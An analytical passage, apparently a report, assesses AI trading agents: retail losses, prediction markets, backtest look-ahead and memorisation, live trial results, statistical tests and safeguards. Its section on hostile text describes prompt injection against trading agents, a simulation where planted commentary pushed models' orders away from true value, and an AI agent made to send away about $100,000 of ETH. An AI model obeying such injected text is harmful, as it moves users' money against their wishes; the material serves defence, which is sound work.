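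Brokerage, taxes and exchange fees came to about ₹249 billion, roughly 27% of the traders' total net loss of ₹917 billion. Without those charges, the same trades would still have lost about ₹668 billion. Some of that was the spread, which the regulator does not count as a transaction cost, and the rest went to better-informed or faster traders. Many of those traders were already using software. Firms trading for their own account made large profits, and 99% of those profits went to firms that used algorithmic orders.

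Patankar and Rath conclude that more trading led to disproportionately larger losses, but their own figures don't support this. Traders with more than ₹10 million of annual turnover traded about 58 times as much, on average, as those with between ₹100,000 and ₹10 million, and lost about 12 times as much. The heavier traders lost 0.4% of the amount they traded, compared with 1.8% for the other group, but they traded so much that they lost an average of ₹487,000 each. An AI agent that makes each trade slightly better but trading much easier could increase its users' total losses in the same way.

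The regulator's records also have limits. They leave out positions still open at the end of the year, and some people may have lost money on options that protected their shares. But hedging can't be the main explanation for the losses, because 35% of those who traded over the two years held no shares or share funds at the end of that period.

The best-known figure in this field is that 97% of day traders lose money, but people often quote it without its conditions. Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, in *Day trading for a living?*, studied everyone who began day trading Brazilian share-index futures between 2013 and 2015 and continued for at least 300 days. Of these, 97% lost money and 0.4% earned more than a bank teller. The most successful made $310 a day on average, with typical daily swings of about $2,560. According to LeCompte, in *Day Trading a Bust?*, 19,646 people had started, and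 BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would've Done Better With 9-to-5 Job* reports that 1,551 lasted, so the 97% figure applies to only about 8% of those who started.

Finance Magnates reports that about 30% of the people who traded for only one day made a profit, ten times the rate among those who persisted, even though losers have more reason to quit. This doesn't necessarily mean that practice made the persistent traders worse, because a small daily disadvantage adds up. A trader whose average daily loss is a tenth of the size of a normal daily swing has about a 46% chance of a profit on any one day but, if the days are independent, only about a 4% chance of being ahead after 300. A good fortnight with a trading agent therefore proves very little.

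### Who gains and loses on prediction markets

Every trade on Polymarket is public, so researchers can study all its accounts rather than only one broker's. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examined 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. According to Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less*, the data covered 2.4 million users from November 2022 to March 2026, and 69% of them lost money. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders and waited, while unsuccessful ones mostly used market orders.

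Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June. The median user made 46 trades and lost less than $2. Among the 11% who made at least 1,000 trades, the typical loss was about $140, and 33% lost more than $1,000 while 27% gained that much. Pew chose accounts from the latest trades on ten busy events, which probably favoured frequent traders, and it could not tell when one person had several accounts. The sample excludes Polymarket's newer US platform.

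Kalshi does not publish results by account, so estimates for its users are rougher. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) puts takers' losses at $583.5 million on more than $32 billion of volume, or about 1.8%. The title equates takers with ordinary users, but professionals accept offers too, and some ordinary users post them. Bürgi and colleagues found a far worse average return of about −20% on Kalshi contracts up to April 2025, though this appears to be an average across contracts rather than dollars. A third of the prices in their data were 10 cents or less. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. For someone deciding how to use Kalshi, the large losses on long shots are more useful to know about than the average.

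In research described by The Edge Singapore, Della Vedova found that accounts he identified as retail traders picked the right outcome in these markets more often than bots did. They still lost tens of millions of dollars because they traded late and at bad prices. Most of the bots also lost money, but the winners made enough to put the bots ahead as a group.

Agents could post limit orders for people who would otherwise take the first price on the screen, but the gain may be smaller than it looks. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) covers about a day of trading in Polymarket's five-minute bets on bitcoin's price, in which takers paid a 1.8% fee and makers paid nothing. Makers finished $45,300 ahead and retail accounts $66,700 behind. But 91.4% of the persistent makers' profit came when the contracts paid out, rather than from buying and selling before then. They made most of their money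 by holding the right contracts at the right price, which an agent can't do just by switching to limit orders.

### What an agent could do better

Software can plausibly help investors by comparing costs, spreading money over more assets and avoiding errors that people make repeatedly. One such error is the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. It can leave an investor with tax to pay on the gains and a portfolio full of losing investments.

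*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) examines a tool that an Indian broker introduced in 2015. The tool calculated a better-balanced share portfolio and placed all the necessary trades after one click, so it resembles a trading agent with human approval, although it used no language model. Investors who had held only one or two shares roughly doubled the number of companies they owned, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Across all users, the disposition effect, measured as how much likelier they were to sell a winner than a loser on a given day, fell by about 30%, from about 2 percentage points to about 1.4.

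The results were worse for people who already held more than ten shares. They traded more, paid more in fees and got no better returns. Across all users, monthly fees rose by about 15%, and people logged in on 11 days a month instead of 10.

People may have tried the tool just when they wanted to trade more anyway, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore looked at days when the broker's staff phoned clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who missed the call. The improvement in behavioural errors remained, but the fall in volatility disappeared. The two groups were still not fully comparable, because everyone who used the tool had agreed to try it, while some of those who missed the call would have refused.

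The most effective part was diversification for people who badly needed it. Catalyst starts from the user's own thesis, so it may instead concentrate the portfolio around one strong opinion. It could still warn a user who already owns a lot of oil shares that another bet on oil adds to the same risk, and that warning might be worth more than any improvement in the trade itself.

Usage figures are easier to find than returns for the newer agents. Roberts reports that more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents by late September, and that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so the total probably includes price checks and other requests as well as trades. These figures do not show whether customers traded more than before or whether they made money.

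### Whether cheaper trading saves money

An agent can lower the cost of each trade and still raise the yearly bill by trading more often. In *Who Is Minding the Store?*, Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) used 150,000 randomised trades to simulate a broker that sent orders to the wholesalers with the best past prices, which cut trading costs by 34%. If an agent achieved the same saving, trading about 1.5 times as often would bring its user's total cost back to the original level. The agent probably couldn't achieve that saving on its own, because the broker normally decides where to send an order. It would have to help the user choose a better broker, and an agent built into one broker's app is unlikely to suggest another.

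In April 2017, Taiwan halved its tax on day trades from 0.3% to 0.15%, providing a direct test of what people do when trading gets cheaper. Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026) describes how Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin followed about 14,000 accounts that had day traded in the previous year. Their day-trading volume rose by 30%. The tax saving should have raised these investors' average portfolio return by more than 1% if they had kept trading as before, but the return fell by 0.8%.

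The tax rate halved and volume rose to 1.3 times its earlier level, so the day traders paid about 35% less tax on their day trades. They still lost more money, because many of the extra trades were bad ones. Investors with the smallest accounts, who typically lost money on each trade, increased their trading by 45%, while those with the largest increased it by 22%. Chen and Lin estimate that the less sophisticated investors' losses rose from about 6% of their portfolios a year to about 9%. The day traders also became more careless, placing more orders at round-number prices, leaving more old orders unattended and concentrating more on shares in the news.

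Software could prevent some of that carelessness, since it can check an old order every minute and need not favor round numbers. The rise in trading is harder to prevent. Taiwan's reform made trades cheaper, while an agent mainly makes them easier. People may not respond to both in the same way, but the Indian optimizer also made trading easier, and its better-diversified users traded more for no extra return. Agents will most likely help people who would have made the same trades anyway, and harm some of those who trade more because it is easier.

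A product could limit the harm by giving users a yearly budget for trading costs. If each round trip costs 0.2% of the amount traded, a budget of 1% of the account would cover five round trips of the whole account, or fifty that each use a tenth of it. The agent could show how much of the budget each proposed trade would use, next to the button that accepts it.

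## How to test whether an agent's strategy makes money

A budget for trading costs limits how much an investor can waste, but the trades are worth making only if the agent's strategy has an edge. This means that its expected return after costs is higher than that of a simple alternative with similar risk. The most careful recent test, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), suggests that language models don't have an edge by default. Six models traded replays of three periods in the US stock market, and none of the 91 runs gave significant evidence of an edge.

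The models ranged from a small one that anyone can download to mid-size commercial ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They saw public prices and headlines but had no research tools or private data, so a stronger model with better information might do better. They also had to form their own views, while Catalyst's agents start from the user's. Evidence about Catalyst would have to come from testing its own product. That takes six steps: choosing a fair comparison, fixing the rules, running a backtest, running a live trial, subtracting costs, and checking whether luck could explain the result.

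### Choosing a fair comparison

Buy and hold is a fair comparison only if it carries about as much risk as the agent's strategy. In 2022 a fund tracking the S&P 500 index lost 18.6%, while Wang's agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 8.4% on average. The cash they held can explain the smaller loss. Their beta, the percentage by which a portfolio tends to move when the market moves 1%, was 0.46. An investor with 46% in the index fund and the rest in cash would have lost about 8.6%, before any interest on the cash. In 2026 agents running on the same model gained 6.3% with a beta of 0.70, while an investor with 70% in the index fund and the rest in cash would have gained about 8.5%.

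Wang's full adjustment also allowed for the agents' leanings towards small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The remaining return, called alpha, is an estimate of the edge. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year across all the runs, with a plausible range (95% interval) of −4.7% to just above zero, so the agents' choices of shares probably added nothing and may have cost money.

The table shows total returns from the runs in which Wang hid the companies' names and the dates, averaged for each model.

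| | January to November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 available shares, held equally | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
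| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the index fund in 2020 but earned far less than the 56 shares it was choosing from. Those shares did so well because Wang picked companies that are large today, and such companies have usually prospered since 2020. The benchmark therefore has to use the same list of assets as the agent.

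The trend-following rule, which buys shares whose recent average price has risen above their longer-term average, made more than every model in both rising periods. But it was the best of five textbook rules that Wang tried. Another of the five lost 6.5% in 2026, and an investor choosing a rule in January could easily have chosen that one. The trend-following rule's success shows that the agents missed an opportunity, but buy and hold is a more reliable standard.

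The right comparison also depends on the instrument. If an agent trades bitcoin with an average of two times leverage, the alternative is holding bitcoin at the same leverage. With event contracts there is no market to hold, so cash is a reasonable comparison. For the corn farmer, the right measure is how steady her income is, not the profit on the futures.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Anyone who tries enough versions of a strategy will find one that did well on past prices, so testers should write down the assets, dates, benchmark, costs and number of versions before they see any results. For a trading agent, they should also record the model's version, exact prompt, tools and data. Nof1, a lab that runs trading contests between models, found that small changes in a prompt's wording could sharply alter how often a model traded and how much it held, according to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha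 Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

Wang's work on prompts shows how easily an early result can mislead. In a pilot with three models, adding four risk rules to the prompt raised returns by an average of 7.3 percentage points and helped in eight of nine comparisons. In a second study, which ran one of those models more times, the same rules lowered returns by an average of 7.5 points, with an uncertainty range of −23.1 to +6.2 points. The rules' real effect on returns is therefore still unknown, though a company that had run only the pilot could have advertised the improvement in good faith.

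The agents did follow the rules, though. When GPT-5.6 Luna was told to hold at least 30% in cash if markets looked uncertain or weak, its average share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six comparisons. So an agent with no edge can still be useful to an investor who already has a sensible plan and wants software to carry it out.

Catalyst can decide in advance how it will score its users' strategies, including which accounts it will count, when the measurement will start and end, and what it will compare the results with. It can't set the strategies themselves in advance, because each user brings a new one.

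### Why backtests of language models mislead

A backtest is cheap and can cover years of trading in a few hours. Its main weakness is look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time of the simulated trade. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes several ways this happens. For example, a price average centred on Wednesday includes Thursday's and Friday's prices, and an article about a company's past may reflect what its author learned later.

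A backtest can make a losing strategy look profitable if it gets the timing of news wrong by even a few hours. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock for a day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But many companies report their results after the market closes at 4 p.m., so the backtest often traded at prices from before the news came out. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

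Even if the data are handled carefully enough to prevent that error, the model may have read during training what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the real ranking was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be chance.

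Other researchers have found even more exact recall. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites work by Benhenda in which models exactly reproduced S&P 500 prices from before their cut-off. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, the study *The Memorization Problem* found that models could recall exact index levels and economic figures from before the cut-off but none from after it.

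The same survey cites a study called *Profit Mirage*, in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the cut-off. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the interest on cash, divided by its volatility, and is usually quoted per year. A fall of that size would cut a backtested ratio of 1.5 to roughly 0.6 or 0.7. Some of the fall could have come from a harder market in the later months, since a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from the effect of the cut-off.

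*DatedGPT* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing two versions of a model on the same headlines. One was trained only on text available before the year in question, and the other was also trained on later text. In portfolios based on the models' readings of the headlines, the later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 in one family of models and from 0.86 to 1.46 in another, but did not raise it in a third.

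Memory doesn't always help a model trade. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when Wang revealed the companies' real names, despite how much it remembered about 2022. The survey also describes a test in which hiding company names improved returns within the training period, because the model's general knowledge of the companies had distracted it more than hindsight had helped. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of memory for each model and task, rather than subtract a standard percentage from every backtest result.

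FINCAD and FINSABER are partial remedies. FINCAD, the method proposed in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, subtracts what a prompt makes the model recall, and the survey reports that it cut inflated returns by up to 67.1%. FINSABER, a testing framework by Li, Kim and colleagues, covers two decades and more than 100 securities. It guards against leaks in the data and the omission of companies that failed, but not against what the model remembers.

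Testing only on dates after the model's knowledge cut-off is the cleanest remedy, but it leaves only a short period to test on. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites research showing that short periods overstate the results of strategies that use language models. It also notes that a model's knowledge can end months before the date its vendor gives, which makes any comparison of results before and after that date less reliable. An agent that can search the web during a backtest can cheat more simply by looking up the answer.

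Any builder could copy Wang's check for leaks in the data. It replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then confirms that everything the agent saw up to that day stays the same. The first version chose the days by a fixed formula, and in the 2026 runs it missed every planted leak that lasted only a day. After Wang moved the checks to days when the agents made decisions, the checks caught all 48 planted leaks.

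Despite these problems, backtests are useful for rejecting strategies. A strategy that loses money even when hindsight may have helped it probably isn't worth a live trial. A profitable backtest only justifies further testing.

### What live trials have found

In a live trial, the agent trades before the prices that determine its results exist, so neither it nor its builder can use them. The trial closest to Catalyst's product comes from DX Research Group, a lab whose users set up their own agents with sliders and written instructions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the lab's systems. In one, which ran from June to August 2026, agents traded perpetual futures on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, mostly with $10,000 of simulated money each. In the final week, 15% of the 117 active agents made money, compared with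 53% of a sample of 4,828 retail accounts on the same exchange.

That comparison may make the retail traders look better than they were. The sample came from a leaderboard and included only people with $1,000 to $100,000 in their accounts, so it could have missed those who had already lost nearly everything. But the simulation also made the agents look better, because it charged no funding, assumed every order went through at the current price, and closed losing positions later than the real exchange would have. The lab had good reason to prefer a better result, which makes its report of heavy losses more believable.

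A better model might not have helped much. The lab replayed 416 situations from its records with several leading models and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions.

The lab's earlier system let 3,505 users fund agents with real cryptocurrency to trade memecoins, tokens based on internet jokes, for 21 days in February and March 2026. The game charged 2.3% on every trade, and only 16.2% of users finished with a profit. Among the 87 users who set the sliders and never typed instructions in the chat, 41% made a profit. That group was small and self-selected, so the chat may not explain the difference. Still, the result gives companies some reason to doubt that plain language is the best way to direct an agent. Users who wrote specific numbers into their instructions also did better than most.

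Nof1's Alpha Arena is the best-known public contest. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models each traded crypto perpetual futures with $10,000 of real money for 17 days. All six received the same prompt and market data but no news, and could use up to 20 times leverage. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 ended with between $4,126 and $5,799. The six accounts together lost about 30%.

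In a later round, eight models spent two weeks trading contracts that track US technology shares, each in four contests with different instructions. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the combined $320,000 shrank by about a third (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 34.6% in the contest where models could see their rivals' standings, but it gained 12.1% across all four, according to 新浪网. Grok made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418. Qwen3 Max had won the first season with only 43 trades, so neither its result nor its low trade count carried over to the new market.

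By late November 2026 Nof1 had not begun the second full season, which it plans to run with web search and longer reasoning. Other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found that every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A company that publishes only its best agent's return could therefore make almost any contest look like a success.

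Event contracts have had less testing. *PredictionMarketBench* replayed four Kalshi events in January 2026 with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and already old model. The model lost 2.77%, while an agent trading at random lost 0.13%. A simple rule that bet on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.67%, but nearly all of that profit came from one bitcoin event, so four events are too few to recommend the rule.

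### Why the trials disagree

Three academic tests give a more favourable picture. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed 82 trading days that came after the training cut-offs of most of its models. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models live for 50 days and concluded that some used prices and news effectively. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ran four agent designs on several models for two months. All three used models that are now at least a year old.

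| Test | Assets | Comparison | Trading costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench, March to June 2025 | 20 large US shares | Equal amounts of all 20, up 0.4% | None | 8 of 13 models did better, the best gaining 2.5% |
| LiveTradeBench, 50 days | 15 US shares and funds, 10 Polymarket questions | The other models | None | Models that rank high as chatbots were not the best traders |
| When Agents Trade, two months | Tesla, BioMarin, bitcoin, ETH | Holding each asset | None | Varied widely by asset |
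| Alpha Arena, first season, 17 days | Crypto perpetual futures | None | Real | 2 of 6 models made money |
| Alpha Arena, later round, two weeks | Contracts tracking US technology shares | None | Real | 6 of 32 results were profits |

The choice of period explains part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that every agent did worse than buy and hold in the downturn from January to April 2025 and better in the upturn from May to August. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. In Wang's study, by contrast, agents lost less than the index when the market fell and mostly gained less when it rose. A real edge should not depend so heavily on the direction of the market, so both patterns probably reflect the amount and kind of risk the agents took.

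Results also depend on the market and on leverage. Alpha Arena's models could trade with leverage, which magnifies the loss from a bad prediction, while StockBench's could not. The heavy losses in Alpha Arena therefore don't mean that its models predicted prices much worse.

The choice of baseline can make the same result look good or bad. Qian and colleagues highlight an agent whose Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the share. The agent returned 40.8%, while Tesla returned 46.9%. An investor who wanted steadier returns might prefer the agent, but one who wanted the most money would have done better by holding the share. The same agent design lost money on bitcoin with each of three models, while bitcoin gained 0.7%.

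Chen and colleagues write in their summary that most models struggled to beat buy and hold, although 8 of the 13 they tested did. The summary may still be the better guide, because the margins were thin. Kimi-K2, which they ranked first for its mix of return and risk, beat buy and hold by an average of 1.5 percentage points over three runs. Its individual runs typically differed from their average by 1.7 points, so another three runs could easily have erased the lead. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent's design matters more than the model, but their Tesla results for one design ranged from 10.6% to 40.8% when only the model changed.

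### Subtracting the costs

None of the three academic tests charged the agents for trading. At the 0.2% per round trip used earlier, ten or eleven round trips of the whole account would erase even the best StockBench model's 2.1-point lead, and an agent that trades daily could easily make that many in 82 days. Leaving out trading costs matters even more for LiveTradeBench's Polymarket portfolio, because event contracts can have much wider spreads than shares in large companies.

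Small trading costs can erase a strategy's profit, as an example from Wang shows. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored the tone of headlines, its scores slightly predicted the next day's returns. But 82% of its top-ranked shares changed every day, and a cost of 0.027% on each purchase or sale would have erased the profit. The cheapest brokerage account that Schwarz and colleagues measured cost about 0.035%.

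The best way to account for costs is to start from the prices real orders received, then subtract fees, funding, subscriptions and the charge for the AI model. Simulated trades need an estimate of slippage, the difference between the price on the screen and the price an order gets. Tax depends on the investor, so a company should report returns before tax.

Calculating the result without trading costs also helps show why an agent lost money. By late July 2026, DX Research Group's agents on Hyperliquid had lost $217,000 after a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 without it. Fees accounted for about a third of the loss and the trades themselves for the rest, so the agents needed better trading decisions more than lower fees.

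### Checking whether luck explains the result

Suppose a strategy earns an average of 8% a year more than cash, and its yearly return typically varies by 16 percentage points around that average. Its Sharpe ratio, *S*, is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5. The longer the trial, the more precisely it measures the average. After *T* years the uncertainty is the volatility divided by the square root of *T*. Dividing the average return by that uncertainty gives the test statistic:

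test statistic ≈ *S* × √*T*

An agent with no skill will get a value above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty, so researchers often treat 2 as the minimum for taking a result seriously. After one year, the uncertainty in this example is 16 points, twice the return, so the statistic is only 0.5. It takes 16 years for the uncertainty to shrink to 4 points and the statistic to reach 2. Even then, the strategy has only about an even chance of passing, because its measured return is about as likely to fall below its true average as above it.

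| Sharpe ratio | After 50 trading days | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An agent would need an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in a trial of 50 trading days, and hardly any real strategy sustains that. A short trial is therefore weak evidence about an agent's skill, whether it shows a winning streak or finds no edge.

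The formula tests whether a strategy beat cash, which is much easier than beating buy and hold in a rising market. Over two months, the Tesla agent's ratio of 6.47 gives a statistic of about 2.6, only slightly above the 2.4 or so from holding Tesla. To test for an edge, the tester should subtract the fair comparison's daily return from the agent's and apply the formula to the differences.

Testing many agents also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Suppose an agent with no skill has a 5% chance of passing a test. If 20 such agents have independent results, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance at 5%, each agent would have to pass a much stricter test, with a statistic of about 2.8. The same applies to testing 20 prompts, 20 groups of users or 20 periods. Barton and colleagues twice found that only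 one type of agent seemed profitable, but withdrew both findings after checking which dates the results came from.

Repeating a run shows how much the model's answers vary by chance. Pairs of Wang's runs with the same model and period, differing only in the random seed (the number that sets a run's random choices), ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model mostly reflects chance.

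Adding accounts doesn't make a two-week trial conclusive if they all make similar trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in DX Research Group's memecoin game bought the same token within an hour. Their results are closer to one large bet than to 1,544 independent tests.

Testers can learn faster by studying individual decisions. Wang replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. Choices made without skill should rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the real choices ranked at the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs landed in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%, so the runs showed no general tendency towards good decisions.

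Catalyst could do something similar, because each trade starts from a user's thesis. For every request, it could record the simplest way to act on that thesis, such as buying the shares at once without leverage, and compare it with what the agent did at the same level of risk. This would show separately whether the user was right and whether the agent helped, which an account's return combines. It could also show sooner whether the agent helps. Suppose the agent improves each trade by an average of 0.05%, and the improvement has a standard deviation of 0.5%. After 1,000 independent trades, the test statistic is about 3.2. If the returns themselves have a standard deviation of 3%, testing the raw returns for the same improvement would give a statistic of only about 0.5.

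### The results Catalyst would have to publish

The "hundreds of millions" in trading volume can't answer any of these questions, and even full returns from a pilot of a couple of weeks would settle little. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would have a test statistic of only about 0.2 by then. To let outsiders judge its users' results, Catalyst would have to publish at least the following:

- **All the accounts.** The count should include everyone who placed a trade through an agent, even if they later closed the account or lost everything. Staff accounts and simulated money belong in separate totals.
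- **Returns after every cost.** The median return, the share of accounts that made money and the results of the worst tenth would show what ordinary users experienced. An average alone could hide many losers behind a few big winners.
- **The total gain or loss in dollars, with deposits and withdrawals removed.** Otherwise new deposits could make a losing group of accounts appear to grow.
- **A comparison at similar risk.** Each account needs one that matches its assets and average leverage over the same dates.
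- **Risk.** Users need to know the largest fall from peak value, the typical and highest leverage, and how many accounts had a position closed by force.
- **Costs and trading frequency.** Fees, spreads, funding and model charges should appear separately, along with the number of round trips per account.
- **Daily returns for the whole group.** With these, anyone could calculate the Sharpe ratio and the test statistic.
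- **Results by type of user and instrument.** Beginners need separate figures from power traders, and hedges need separate figures from bets.
- **A record of proposals.** It should include the ones users declined and the simplest alternative to each, with times and prices.
- **Changes and failed versions.** Dates for each change of model or prompt would show which results belong to the current product, and a count of abandoned strategies would show how hard the company had searched for a good one.

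An outside auditor should check these figures against statements from the brokers or exchanges that hold the money. A year of figures would probably be too little to prove a modest edge, but they could reveal a serious problem much sooner, such as most users losing money while similar investors gained.

Catalyst could also admit people from its waitlist by lottery and ask both the winners and those still waiting to share their brokerage statements. Because the two groups would differ only by chance, comparing them would show whether access to the agents left people richer or poorer. The comparison would include the effect of any extra trading, which tests of the agents alone can't measure.

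## What can go wrong with a trading agent, and which checks catch it

Even a strategy with an edge will lose money if the software executes it incorrectly. Catalyst has published no error rates, and its only known safeguards are the user's acceptance and the education tools it is still building. The faults described here can affect any trading agent, and a user can spot most of them without technical knowledge.

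### How each fault shows

An agent can misread an instruction and propose the wrong order. "Sell 50 Ford" could mean 50 shares or $50 worth, and at the earlier price of $12.50 a share, 50 shares would sell for $625. The user can catch the mistake if, before accepting, they see a plain summary of whether the order buys or sells, the number of shares, the total in dollars and the holding that would remain. Ordinary code should produce this summary from the order itself, because a language model might describe what the user wanted while the order does something else.

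Language models have confused buying with selling in tests, a mistake that can be especially expensive. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave several models coloured signals about whether an asset had probably gained or lost value. When green meant a gain and red a loss, the models made no outright errors. After the economists swapped the colours, the models bought on the bad signal or sold on the good one in 25% of decisions. A trading agent could encounter swapped colours in practice, since Chinese price screens show rises in red. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

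An invented or stale fact is harder to spot because the order may still match the request. It can be caught when a price, date or headline in the agent's explanation doesn't match the original source. The software should attach a source and a time to every fact it uses, and block trades based on a price more than a few seconds old. A limit order is a useful second check. If the agent uses an old price of $12.50 and the share now costs $14, an order to pay no more than $12.60 won't go through.

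Accurate but irrelevant material can also distort a recommendation. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an investment experiment in which cues with no bearing on the payoff changed what language models recommended. A developer can test for this by removing the irrelevant material and rerunning the request. If the recommendation changes, the agent should not trade on it.

Repeated orders often happen because the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent sends the order again. The user then sees two identical entries in the account and a holding twice the intended size. To prevent this, the software can give each intended trade its own number, so that the broker rejects a second order with the same number. Catching an oversized order, such as 1,600 shares instead of 16, requires a separate limit on order size.

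Professional firms make such mistakes too. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while handling 212 orders from retail customers. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC. The software didn't use a language model, and Knight had staff assigned to monitor it.

When a strategy keeps running after conditions change, no single order looks suspicious, because each one follows the instruction. The signs are losses outside the range of earlier tests, much more frequent trading, or a reason for the trade that no longer applies. Suppose the corn farmer sells her whole crop to a local buyer in September. Her futures then become a bet on falling prices instead of a hedge, but nothing in her brokerage account has changed. Every standing instruction therefore needs an end date and a statement of what would make it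 pointless, and the agent should ask the user again when the date arrives or the condition is met.

### Hostile text and false news

An agent that reads websites and social media can come across text that someone wrote to control it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the outside text together, and it can't always tell which one it should take instructions from. The usual sign is a trade or transfer that the user's requests don't explain.

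The best checks are permissions that the model can't change. An agent that isn't allowed to withdraw money can't send it to a thief, whatever it reads. The Block's *Catena Labs lands $30 million Series A* describes a startup that builds such controls for financial agents, including spending limits, lists of approved recipients, caps on what an account may hold, and a record of every action. A ban on withdrawals doesn't stop someone who owns an obscure token from profiting when agents buy it. A list of permitted assets that excludes thinly traded ones would reduce that danger.

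False news can do damage even when it contains no hidden command. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this in a simulated market where agents could see a share's price and an accurate estimate of its value. With ordinary market commentary, every order the agents placed moved the price towards the true value. The researchers then supplied eight comments each round that all claimed the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to use a lower one. The proportion of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

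That was a severe test, because all the commentary agreed and the agents could not look elsewhere, so the results don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed. But they show that giving an agent the correct figure is not enough if everything else it reads contradicts it. A second source would help, provided it isn't repeating the first.

Past incidents have involved both theft and false news. In March 2025 an intruder got into the operator's control panel for AIXBT, an AI agent that posts about crypto, and made the agent send away roughly $100,000 of ETH. Because the intruder used the control panel, the theft would have succeeded even if the model had resisted every hostile text. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US shares fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, and many observers blamed programs that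 traded on headlines. An investor whose software sold at the bottom would still have lost money.

### What limits can and cannot stop

Limits can catch a fault even when nobody has identified its cause, but they have to cover the right quantity. Suppose a user puts $10,000 in an agent's account and sets a limit of $500 per trade. The agent's rule has the same flaw as the earlier one for ROAR stock, so while a share is down 2% on the day, the agent buys $500 worth every minute. After 20 minutes it has committed the whole $10,000, because the software compares each order with the $500 limit and never adds them up.

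The next morning the share opens another 15% lower. The table shows what would have happened if the user had added one more check.

| Check added to the $500 limit | Trades placed | Money committed | Loss the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| No more than $1,000 of purchases a day | 2 | $1,000 | $150 |
| Only $2,000 in the agent's account | 4 | $2,000 | $300 |
| One purchase per signal | 1 | $500 | $75 |
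| Sell everything once losses reach $200 | 20 | $10,000 | $1,500 |

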